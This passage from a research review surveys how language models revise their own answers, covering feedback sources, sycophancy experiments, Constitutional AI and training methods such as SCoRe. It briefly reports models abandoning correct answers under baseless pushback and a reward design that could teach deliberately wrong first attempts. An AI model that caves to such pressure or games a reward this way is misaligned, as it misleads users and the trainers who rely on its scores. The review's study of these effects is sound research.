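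A model can also correct an answer without recognising what was wrong with it. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) examined responses involving stereotypes about gender, age and nationality. When models corrected their answers, they also identified the stereotype correctly in at most 67% of cases. In the other cases, the request to revise seems to have worked as a better prompt than the original.

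In mathematics, a model's second answer may be a new attempt at the problem rather than a correction of the first. In Li's experiment, allowing up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed from 26.8% to 67.9%, and the share that Claude 3 Haiku fixed from 29.1% to 60.8%. DeepSeek-Chat fixed only one more. The test included only answers that were initially wrong, so these figures don't measure how many correct answers the extra rounds would have made wrong.

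If revision is partly a fresh attempt, a system can revise several answers and choose among them by vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) corrects each of several sampled solutions, then takes the most common answer. Suppose five of eight solutions are right and correction ruins one of them. The right answer still has four votes, and it wins unless all four wrong solutions give the same answer. An isolated mistake in revision therefore usually doesn't change the result, though repairs that recur across several solutions can.

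## Revising a whole answer with outside information

When a model reviews its own answer without help, it often misjudges whether the answer is wrong. External feedback can help it detect errors. Some feedback shows only that the answer contains a mistake, while other feedback also locates the mistake or provides what the model needs to correct it.

| Feedback | Detection | Localisation | Repair |
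|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong signal | Yes | No | No |
| Failing test with its error message | Yes, for the cases tested | Partly | No, though it may show the expected output |
| Retrieved fact | Only if the model compares it with the answer | Often | Sometimes contains the right answer |
| Critique from another model | Yes | Usually | Often suggests a change |
| A person's bare objection | A claim without evidence | No | No |
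| Written principle of conduct | No, but gives a standard to check against | No | Describes what the new response should be like |

The table assumes that the feedback is accurate. A faulty test or a mistaken critic can lead a model to ruin a right answer.

### A right-or-wrong signal

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can work even when the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded. The model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model reads the record of what it did and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do next time. The system then resets the task, and the model tries again with the note in its prompt. The system usually keeps only the last one to three notes, and the model's weights never change.

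One test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it found the mug on desk 1 but didn't use the lamp there, then went to desk 2 and got stuck. The only feedback was that the attempt had failed, so the model had to work out its own mistake. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

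With such notes, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The evaluator was a crude rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Detecting failure can therefore be very simple when a failing agent repeats itself. The method needs a task that can be restarted without harm, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than in the real world.

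On 100 HotpotQA questions, the notes raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when it could search Wikipedia. Each answer was compared with the true one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. The break rate was therefore zero by construction, as in Huang and colleagues' oracle experiments, and Kamoi and colleagues class the set-up as unrealistic for that reason. Another HotpotQA test is more informative about the notes themselves. Showing the model its previous attempt with a note about it improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing it the attempt alone.

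On WebShop, a simulated online shop, however, the notes were unhelpful and the agent showed no sign of improving, so Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-automation agent that writes a note after an unsuccessful action and stores at most three notes.

A model can also misdiagnose its failures consistently. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, gave Qwen3-8B a right-or-wrong signal on 100 of the harder HotpotQA questions. The model wrote its notes freely in one version. In the other, the decoding software required it to choose one of five error types, such as a faulty inference or a search in the wrong paragraph, and then state a rule for avoiding it. Accuracy was 50% with free notes and 38% with required categories. The model's first diagnosis attributed the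 failure to the answer's format in 96 of 100 cases, and on 58 questions the model repeated the same formatting error on every attempt.

The drop in accuracy falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.059). The comparison also favours free notes, since 55 of the questions were chosen because the model had solved them with free notes in an earlier run. The 96 identical diagnoses don't depend on that comparison, and they show that an 8-billion-parameter model may learn little from being told only that it is wrong.

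### Failing tests and error messages

Programs are well suited to correction because a computer can run them. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues had a model write a program, run it, explain the code in plain language, and use the results and the explanation to write a new version. The model repeated these steps until the feedback indicated that the program was correct, up to a limit of ten rounds. Most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer.

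In one example, a model must write a database query to find which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. Its first query returns customers with either status. While explaining the query, the model notices from the code alone that it doesn't match the word "both" in the question, and it replaces OR with AND. Running the new query returns an empty table, because no single order can have two statuses at once. After seeing this result, the model writes a query that finds the customers with each status separately and keeps those on both lists.

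Their experiments on translating C++ programs to Python nearly separate detection from the other two tasks. Each of the 560 problems had ten tests.

| Feedback | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 80.4% | 89.1% | 77.3% |
| The model's own verdict, without running the tests | 83.4% | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| A message that the program is wrong, based on the tests | 89.3% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
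| Results of the failed tests | 91.6% | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Results of the failed tests and the model's explanation | 92.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, gained mostly from being reliably told when its program was wrong. GPT-4 gained only 3.6 points from this, and another 7.9 from seeing how the program had failed. These scores are somewhat inflated because the tests that triggered a revision also graded the final program, so the model never revised a program that would have passed. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the model saw only one of the three tests, and GPT-4 still improved from 72.8% to 80.6%.

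An error message reports how a run ended, but the mistake may have occurred much earlier. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) therefore distinguishes feedback collected after a program has run from feedback collected during the run, such as the values of its variables at each stage. These intermediate values can help locate the mistake, which a wrong final output can't do. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by having the model write out what it thought each line would do. For GPT-4 on MBPP, this gave no improvement over test results alone, perhaps because a model that misunderstands its code will also describe its execution incorrectly.

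Many programming tasks come without tests, so Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to six tests for each problem. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on MBPP to tests that were too lenient. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. But a lenient test only leaves a wrong program in place, which cannot push accuracy below the starting point. Unless the drop was due to chance, the model must also have broken correct programs. This probably happened because 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct, and each of these false failures prompted the model to change working code.

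Revising without tests can be worse than revising with imperfect ones. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt. When it wrote notes and revised without running tests, it solved 52%, because it had no test results to signal when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. Running tests without writing notes left the score at 60%, and doing both raised it to 68%. Each change in the score amounts to four problems, so the pattern is only suggestive.

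### Facts from a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave models a tool suited to each task. For factual questions the tool was Google, since running a program cannot supply a missing fact. The model first answers without searching, reasoning step by step. It then evaluates whether the answer is plausible and true, writes a search query and receives up to 400 characters from the top result. After up to seven of these searches, it states what is wrong with the answer and writes a new one. The model checks and revises its answer in this way for up to three rounds, stopping early if the answer no longer changes.

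The table gives ChatGPT's scores on 500 questions from each of three tests. The fourth row is for ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it works out its first answer.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| ReAct | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |
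| Vote over ten answers, no search | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |

Search produced most of the improvement on all three tests, but some of that improvement has nothing to do with correction. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test should also let the model search before its first answer. On HotpotQA, ReAct came within about a point of CRITIC, so most of the gain there may come from access to Google. CRITIC beat ReAct by 10 points or more on the other two tests. A draft can make searching easier because it gives the model a specific claim to look up. Voting without search matched CRITIC on TriviaQA.

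Gou and colleagues' results in mathematics are more mixed than their emphasis on tools suggests. They had models write short programs to solve word problems and used a Python interpreter to check the programs. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it. On SVAMP, a simpler set of word problems, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell by 3.3 points both with and without the interpreter.

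An interpreter reliably detects crashes, but it raises no error when the arithmetic is correct and the set-up is wrong, just as the calculator raised none in the puppy problem.

### Repairing an answer or starting again

Tests can check new programs as easily as repaired ones, so a system limited to 20 programs could write all 20 from scratch and keep any that pass. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with repair. In its repair procedure, the model writes several programs and runs them against the full set of tests. For each program that fails, the model gets the error message, explains the fault and writes a repaired version.

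On 300 problems from APPS, a set of harder programming challenges, GPT-4 did slightly better by repairing its programs than by writing fresh ones when it started from many drafts. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that more drafts make it more likely that one is close to a working solution, and that repeatedly repairing a program built on the wrong idea achieves little.

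Across the settings tested, GPT-4's best gain from repair over fresh sampling was 8%, and GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS overall. Counting tokens instead of programs gave similar trends. The gains are small partly because repair tends to succeed on problems that a fresh attempt would also solve.

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim for repair, reporting that it can match methods that sample more than ten times as many programs. The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments selected from fresh samples differently. In one of Chen and colleagues' main comparisons, on database queries, no tests were available, so the system chose among fresh samples by taking the most common result and missed correct programs that were in the minority. In Olausson and colleagues' experiments, the system could use tests to find any correct program, however rare, which makes fresh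 samples much more valuable.

The quality of the explanation also limits repair. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs using either their explanations or its own. The share of repairs that passed the tests was 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. In both conditions the tests had already shown that the program was wrong, so the difference came from how well the explanations identified the fault and suggested a fix.

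A stronger model can also act as the critic. When GPT-4 explained the faults in GPT-3.5's programs, GPT-3.5 did better on APPS than it did with its own explanations or with fresh samples. This supports the idea that self-correction is limited mainly by how well the model explains its faults, but the method is less useful in practice because anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it to write the program.

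Kamoi and colleagues reviewed these and other studies up to May 2024 and concluded that models can correct their responses when reliable external feedback is available. They counted program interpreters as a fair source of feedback because a model cannot easily use one before a program exists. They considered it unresolved whether correction beats other uses of the same computation, because few studies had compared it with strong alternatives.

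### Checking and revising mathematical proofs

A proof in ordinary mathematical language cannot be checked by running tests, and a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade such proofs. It reads the problem, the proof and a marking guide, but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. When the list is accurate, the verifier both detects errors and locates them.

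The list of faults may be inaccurate, because a verifier rewarded only for its scores could score a bad proof correctly while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the reports, as scored by this second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

In the final system, a single model both writes and verifies the proofs. It receives no new information while working on a problem, so this is intrinsic self-correction, even though the model learned to verify partly from proofs that mathematicians had marked. The training seems to have been essential. When Shao and colleagues had earlier prompted a proof-writing model to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

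They tested two ways of revising. In the simpler one, the model writes a proof and an assessment of it, then receives both and tries again, stopping after eight attempts or when it gives itself full marks. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average scores improved substantially as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. But the team scored the proofs with its own verifier, which shares much of its training with the model that wrote the assessments. If both overlook the same kind of error, a revised proof containing that error could be scored as an improvement.

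The larger procedure starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which produces 4,096 reports before any revision. In each round, it takes the 64 best proofs and revises each one eight times, using a different report each time, preferably one that found faults. This adds 512 proofs per round. The procedure stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the best results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores come from revision combined with a huge search, so they don't show how much revision contributed. On problems the system did not fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs but could not repair them.

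If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can remove the doubt about the verifier, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which works this way, also solved five of the six IMO problems in 2025.

### "Are you sure?"

People often question an answer without giving a reason. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how models respond. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model answers a question that has a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an argument is valid. A simulated user then challenges the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. The challenge is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it contains no information about the question.

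Ten models tested on seven tasks changed 46% of their answers. Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 17 points.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | −35.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |

All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their decisions were better than random. They still lost accuracy because they started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 was about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But its average initial accuracy was 88.4%, so to gain accuracy it had to correct wrong answers at more than 7.6 times the rate at which it made right answers wrong.

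The wording of the challenge had a large effect on scores. "Are you sure?" lowered them by an average of 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. The drop was 22.8 points when the user said a teacher had called the answer wrong, and 17.9 when the user claimed a doctorate in linguistics. A teacher's opinion is normally a reason to recheck an answer, but in this experiment the user mentioned the teacher whether or not the answer was right. The models had no way to detect this, but they could have checked the answer against the question.

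Laban and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe. They fine-tuned the small open model Mistral-7B on artificial conversations of this kind and reduced the loss of accuracy by about 60%, so training can change how readily a model gives in.

These rates describe models from 2023 and may not apply to current ones. However, Zhang's 2026 tests on BoolQ showed that wording still has an effect.

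### Written principles of conduct

Developers also use revision to change how a model behaves. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its response against a written principle and then rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten responses so that later versions behave better without the revision step. The principle sets a standard, but the model has to work out whether and where the response falls short of it.

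Kamoi and colleagues count the original experiments among those with a weak first prompt, because it did not ask the model to avoid harm.

More specific feedback can work better than asking a model to judge its own output. Gou and colleagues tested this with Perspective, a service that scores text for qualities such as insult and profanity. ChatGPT wrote 25 continuations for each of 1,000 harmless prompts, and for 19.2% of the prompts at least one was toxic. Revision guided by Perspective's scores reduced this share to 4.0%, while revision guided by the model's own scores raised it to 22.3%. However, Perspective also scored the final text, so the model had revised using feedback from the same service that measured the result.

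Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, compared a general instruction to avoid bias with critiques from another model. They tested three small open models on questions designed to invite stereotypes. A typical question asks which of two people did something when the context doesn't say, so the right answer is that it is unknown. On questions about age, Mistral-7B first gave the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time. The instruction raised this to 87.0%, and critiques from a larger DeepSeek model raised it to 98.8%. The instruction combined with step-by-step reasoning did just as well, at 99.3%.

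"Unknown" was always the right answer, so a model could score 100% by giving it every time, without recognising any bias. Liu and colleagues found signs of such shallow behaviour in Mistral-7B. When asked which social group each question stereotyped, the model did worse after self-correction than before for four of the six kinds of bias. In a separate test on toxic text, it could make its responses less toxic but was not as good at telling which of two responses was less toxic.

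One paper concludes that models fail to use external feedback effectively, partly because it conflicts with their own reasoning. But this conflict had little effect on accuracy when the feedback gave Mistral-7B the right answer. The model scored between 99.7% and 100% on four kinds of bias when it simply received the answer, and between 98.8% and 99.2% when it also wrote out its own reasoning. It only occasionally followed its own reasoning over the correct answer.

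## Training a model to check and redo complete attempts

A prompt can stop a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it helps much less with fixing wrong answers, so researchers have tried to train models to correct themselves. The obvious way is to fine-tune the model on examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) show why this fails and propose SCoRe, a method that works better.

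### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. After the model answered each problem, they used a second prompt to tell it that the solution might contain an error and ask it to correct any error. They used the same prompt whether the first answer was right or wrong.

Two methods produced the training examples. STaR had the model attempt each training problem twice and kept only the cases where a wrong first attempt led to a right second one. Pair-SFT paired a wrong solution with a separately written right solution to the same problem. Some training sets also included examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The fix and break rates below are calculated from the reported shares of problems whose outcomes changed.

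| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The STaR model was trained only on examples in which a wrong answer was corrected, and it changed right answers to wrong ones even more often than the untrained model did. Adding examples in which both attempts were right reduced the rate of these errors to 4.1%, but the model then corrected wrong answers less often than the untrained model did. A model trained with Pair-SFT and the same kind of added examples changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong in the test.

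Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes. When they measured how much the text of the two attempts differed, they found that the original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

Imitation also fails because the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. To test this, Kumar and colleagues gave the Pair-SFT model two sets of first attempts, one from the original model and one of its own. As training went on, it fixed more of the original model's errors and fewer of its own.

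The same thing happened in programming. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of faulty programs, up from 47.3% and almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But a different model, PaLM 2, had written those programs. When the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. A test that uses another model's errors can therefore make a model look much better at self-correction than it is.

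Imitation can also have the opposite effect to collapse, making a model retry more often but not more successfully. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on responses that begin off-topic, admit the error and then answer properly. With more of these examples in the training data, the model retried more often, but the share of retries that improved the response stayed flat. The training may have taught the model to sound as if it were correcting itself without making it better at self-correction.

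### How SCoRe rewards corrections

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them against the known answers, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model practises on its current mistakes, so the examples no longer go out of date. Collapse remains a problem. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second attempts, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon changed its answer much less often.

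Two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to correct its first attempt, or it can learn to get the first attempt right and then repeat it. Only the first strategy would help the model correct a wrong answer to a new problem, but the reward does not favour it.

Rewarding single attempts has a similar effect. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it failed. They point out that such training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, two independent attempts will agree at least 81% of the time. Training the model with the message "try again" improved its accuracy over several attempts by up to 14%, but the message appeared only after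 wrong answers, as in the earlier oracle experiments.

SCoRe tries to make correction the more rewarding strategy, and it does so in two stages. Let r₁ be 1 if the first attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ be the same for the second attempt. The first stage maximises the average of

r₂ − β × (drift of the first attempt from the original model)

The drift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps first attempts about as good as they were, so the model can increase its reward only by writing better second attempts.

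The second stage rewards both attempts, with a much weaker penalty for drift. The first attempt earns r₁ and the second earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is 10. A second attempt therefore earns 11 for turning a wrong answer right, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −10 for turning a right answer wrong.

A bonus like this could teach a model to write wrong first answers so that it can fix them. SCoRe applies the bonus only when training the second attempt, so a later correction doesn't increase the reward for a wrong first attempt. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, tested a reward without this separation in a side experiment. They gave a whole response a reward of 1.5 if it corrected a wrong first attempt, and gave any other correct response a reward of 1. After 150 training steps, the model got 18.6%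 of first attempts and 77.6% of final answers right on MATH500.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) later used similar training for a system that writes code to reproduce charts, improving the second attempt first and then both attempts together. But reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct their Korean solutions.

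### What SCoRe gained

| Model and test | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, before SCoRe | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

In the paper's abstract, the improvements are 15.6% on MATH and 9.1% on HumanEval. These figures are how much training improved the change in accuracy between attempts. On MATH, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts before training and rose by 4.4 points after it. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers that became wrong fell from 30.0% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers that were fixed rose only from 9.7% to 14.5%. On HumanEval,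 most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong programs.

A successful revision can be small, as one of the corrected solutions shows. The problem gives a number n that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and asks for the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). The model's first attempt correctly reduces this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gives the remainder as 1 instead of 3. The second attempt replaces 8 with its remainder when divided by 7, which is 1, to get 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and a remainder of 3. It doesn't identify the earlier error, but its arithmetic is easier. Kumar and colleagues note that the trained model tends to show more calculation steps when it revises.

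The best single attempt on MATH scored 61.8%, from a model trained only to get single attempts right. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher, but it required generating two responses. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. A vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions that the model had each revised once raised it by 10.5. This comparison equalizes the number of solutions, not tokens, but it is much closer to the fair test that Mirzaei proposes than a comparison with one answer.

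The need for two stages is less clear. On MATH, leaving out the first stage lowered the final score from 64.4% to 61.4%, and leaving out the bonus lowered it to 62.6%. But in *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SCoRe for Qwen2.5-1.5B, since the original code is not public, and found no advantage over simply rewarding both attempts. The model went from 61.9% to 63.9% between attempts with their version of SCoRe, and from 62.1% to 64.0% with the simpler training. The simpler training made the model change its answers far less often, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but the few changes it still made evidently helped. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in ways that affect the comparison.

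### Moving the check inside a single generation

SCoRe has the model make a second attempt even when the first is right. In several later methods, the model writes a verdict on each attempt and tries again only if it judges the attempt wrong. It does this in one output, with no new prompt between attempts.

Xiong and colleagues call their version self-rewarding correction. The model solves the problem, evaluates the solution and ends the evaluation with a fixed phrase that labels the solution correct or wrong. It stops if the label is "correct" and writes a new solution if the label is "wrong". In one example, the model has to calculate the apparent magnitude of a distant star, a measure of how bright the star looks, and answers 7.58. During its evaluation it works through the problem again and gets 20.39, so it has already corrected the answer by the time it labels the first one wrong. It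 then writes out a solution that ends in 20.39.

Untrained models rarely produce this whole sequence, so Xiong and colleagues assembled it in parts. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 50 solutions to each problem and several evaluations of each solution, and kept only the evaluations that matched the true answer. They then told the model which solutions were wrong and collected its successful corrections. They fine-tuned the model on 32,000 of the resulting sequences to teach it the format, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

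In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) began training the same model on only about 3,100 examples, each containing up to four attempts. Problems that were harder for the model had more attempts. The model produced the wrong attempts, but GPT-4 models wrote the checks, which mostly test an answer without solving the problem again. In one problem, 27 increased by twice a number is 39, and the check substitutes the answer 6 to confirm that 27 + 12 = 39.

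Ma and colleagues then compared two kinds of reward. The outcome-level reward depends only on the last attempt, and is 1 if that attempt is right and −1 if it is wrong. The process-level reward gives 1 or −1 to every attempt and every check. Outcome-level rewards worked slightly better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the weaker Qwen2-7B, process-level rewards worked slightly better on MATH500.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOC, which also alternates between solutions and checks until a solution passes. The Llama models in the study wrote all their own training examples. To write a check, a model compared its solution with a correct one and explained any error in two sentences or fewer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each correct solution and each accurate verdict.

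These methods still correct complete attempts, even though nobody intervenes between attempts, so spontaneous correction need not be step-level. On the puppy problem, a model trained in any of these ways would typically carry the mistaken 730 cups through to its answer of 9 bags before checking anything. Zhao and colleagues leave checking partial solutions to future work.

SPOC is also less spontaneous than its name suggests, because its opening prompt tells the model to reflect on each attempt and to write another if it finds an error. The model decides only whether a retry is necessary. S²R and the main version of self-rewarding correction work without this instruction. Their prompts only ask the model to reason step by step and give a final answer.

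### Better first attempts or better correction

Training a model on mathematics can improve both its first attempts and its corrections. A single before-and-after score combines the two effects, so the table shows them separately. All the results are for MATH problems except the one for HumanEval. First-attempt accuracy for S²R is calculated from its final accuracy and its fix and break rates.

| Method and model | First attempt before training | First attempt after training | Final answer | Gain from first attempts | Gain from correction |
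|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval | 53.7% | 52.4% | 64.6% | −1.3 | 12.2 |
| SCoRe, Gemma 2 2B | 16.8% | 23.0% | 24.0% | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Self-rewarding correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.4% | 75.8% | 80.2% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| S²R with outcome-level rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | about 82.9% | 84.4% | about 31.9 | about 1.5 |
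| S²R with process-level rewards, Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | about 59.7% | 65.4% | about 8.5 | about 5.7 |
| SPOC, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| SPOC, Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8% | 77.0% | 77.4% | 11.2 | 0.4 |

In every case except HumanEval, better first attempts account for more of the gain than correction does. The difference is greatest for S²R, which is best known for raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 with about 3,100 examples. Fine-tuning alone produced that increase, before any reinforcement learning. At that stage, the model's fix rate was 6.5% and its break rate was 2.0%, which implies that its first attempts were about 82.0% accurate and that correction slightly lowered the score. Reinforcement learning then doubled the fix rate to 13.6% and halved the break rate, so correction began to help.

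The 51.0% may also understate the untrained model's ability, since Xiong and colleagues measured 65.4% for the same model on the same test. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an equal amount of long reasoning written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, it reached 80.2%. Most of the jump to 81.6% therefore seems to come from learning to write good solutions in the expected form.

SPOC's larger model almost stopped correcting itself. On MATH500, it approved all 385 of its right first attempts, but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Its verdicts were accurate 80% of the time, and approving every attempt would have given 77%. This resembles the collapse that Kumar and colleagues describe, even though SPOC rewards accurate verdicts directly. Xiong and colleagues saw a milder version. For roughly the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, their model's first attempts improved and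 its gain from correction held steady or grew. After that, most of the improvement came from first attempts, and the gain from correction shrank.

The models that still corrected themselves had different weaknesses. After reinforcement learning, Xiong and colleagues' model recognised 98.6% of right solutions but only 47.6% of wrong ones. Its fix rate was about 20%, so it repaired roughly two-fifths of the errors it caught. The S²R model with outcome-level rewards caught about 70% of wrong solutions but had a fix rate of only 13.6%, so its main difficulty was repairing errors. Its first attempts were also more accurate, which probably left it with harder errors to fix.

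Xiong and colleagues tested the effect of poor judgement by replacing a model's verdicts on its own answers with true ones. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 37.1% to 40.3% on MATH when it relied on its own verdicts, and to 46.8% when it received the true ones. Accurate verdicts thus tripled the benefit of correction without any improvement in the model's ability to repair an answer.

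Learning to check might also improve first attempts, in which case the table understates the benefit of correction training. The evidence is mixed. On MATH500, first attempts were 75.8% accurate after training with self-rewarding correction and 79.4% accurate after training with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but no checking. The latter is only 0.8 points below the self-correcting model's final score. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, the model trained to check did better on first attempts, 41.0% against 39.5%. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to revise only when its own check found an error. Its first attempts at MATH500 were 35.1% accurate, compared with 32.4% after training on single attempts, and correction added another 1.6 points.

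## Training a model to correct a step as it writes

To learn to correct a step immediately, a model needs examples in which the correction comes right after the mistake. Such text is rare because, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, people who notice a mistake while writing usually just delete it. Researchers therefore have to make the examples themselves.

### How S3C-MATH makes its examples

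Yan and colleagues started with MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 mathematics questions with correct step-by-step solutions. Their procedure has five stages.

1. Split the examples into five equal parts. Fine-tune Llama-3-8B on four parts and use it to sample steps for the fifth. Repeat until each part has been the fifth.
2. Take a solution from the fifth part, keep its first few steps, and have the model write several versions of the next step at a high temperature.
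3. Add each version to the correct steps before it and have the model finish the solution 16 times. Label the new step wrong only if none of the 16 attempts reaches the true answer.
4. Insert the wrong step into the original solution, just before the correct step. Between the two, add an admission of error, a reflection on what went wrong and a description of how to improve it.
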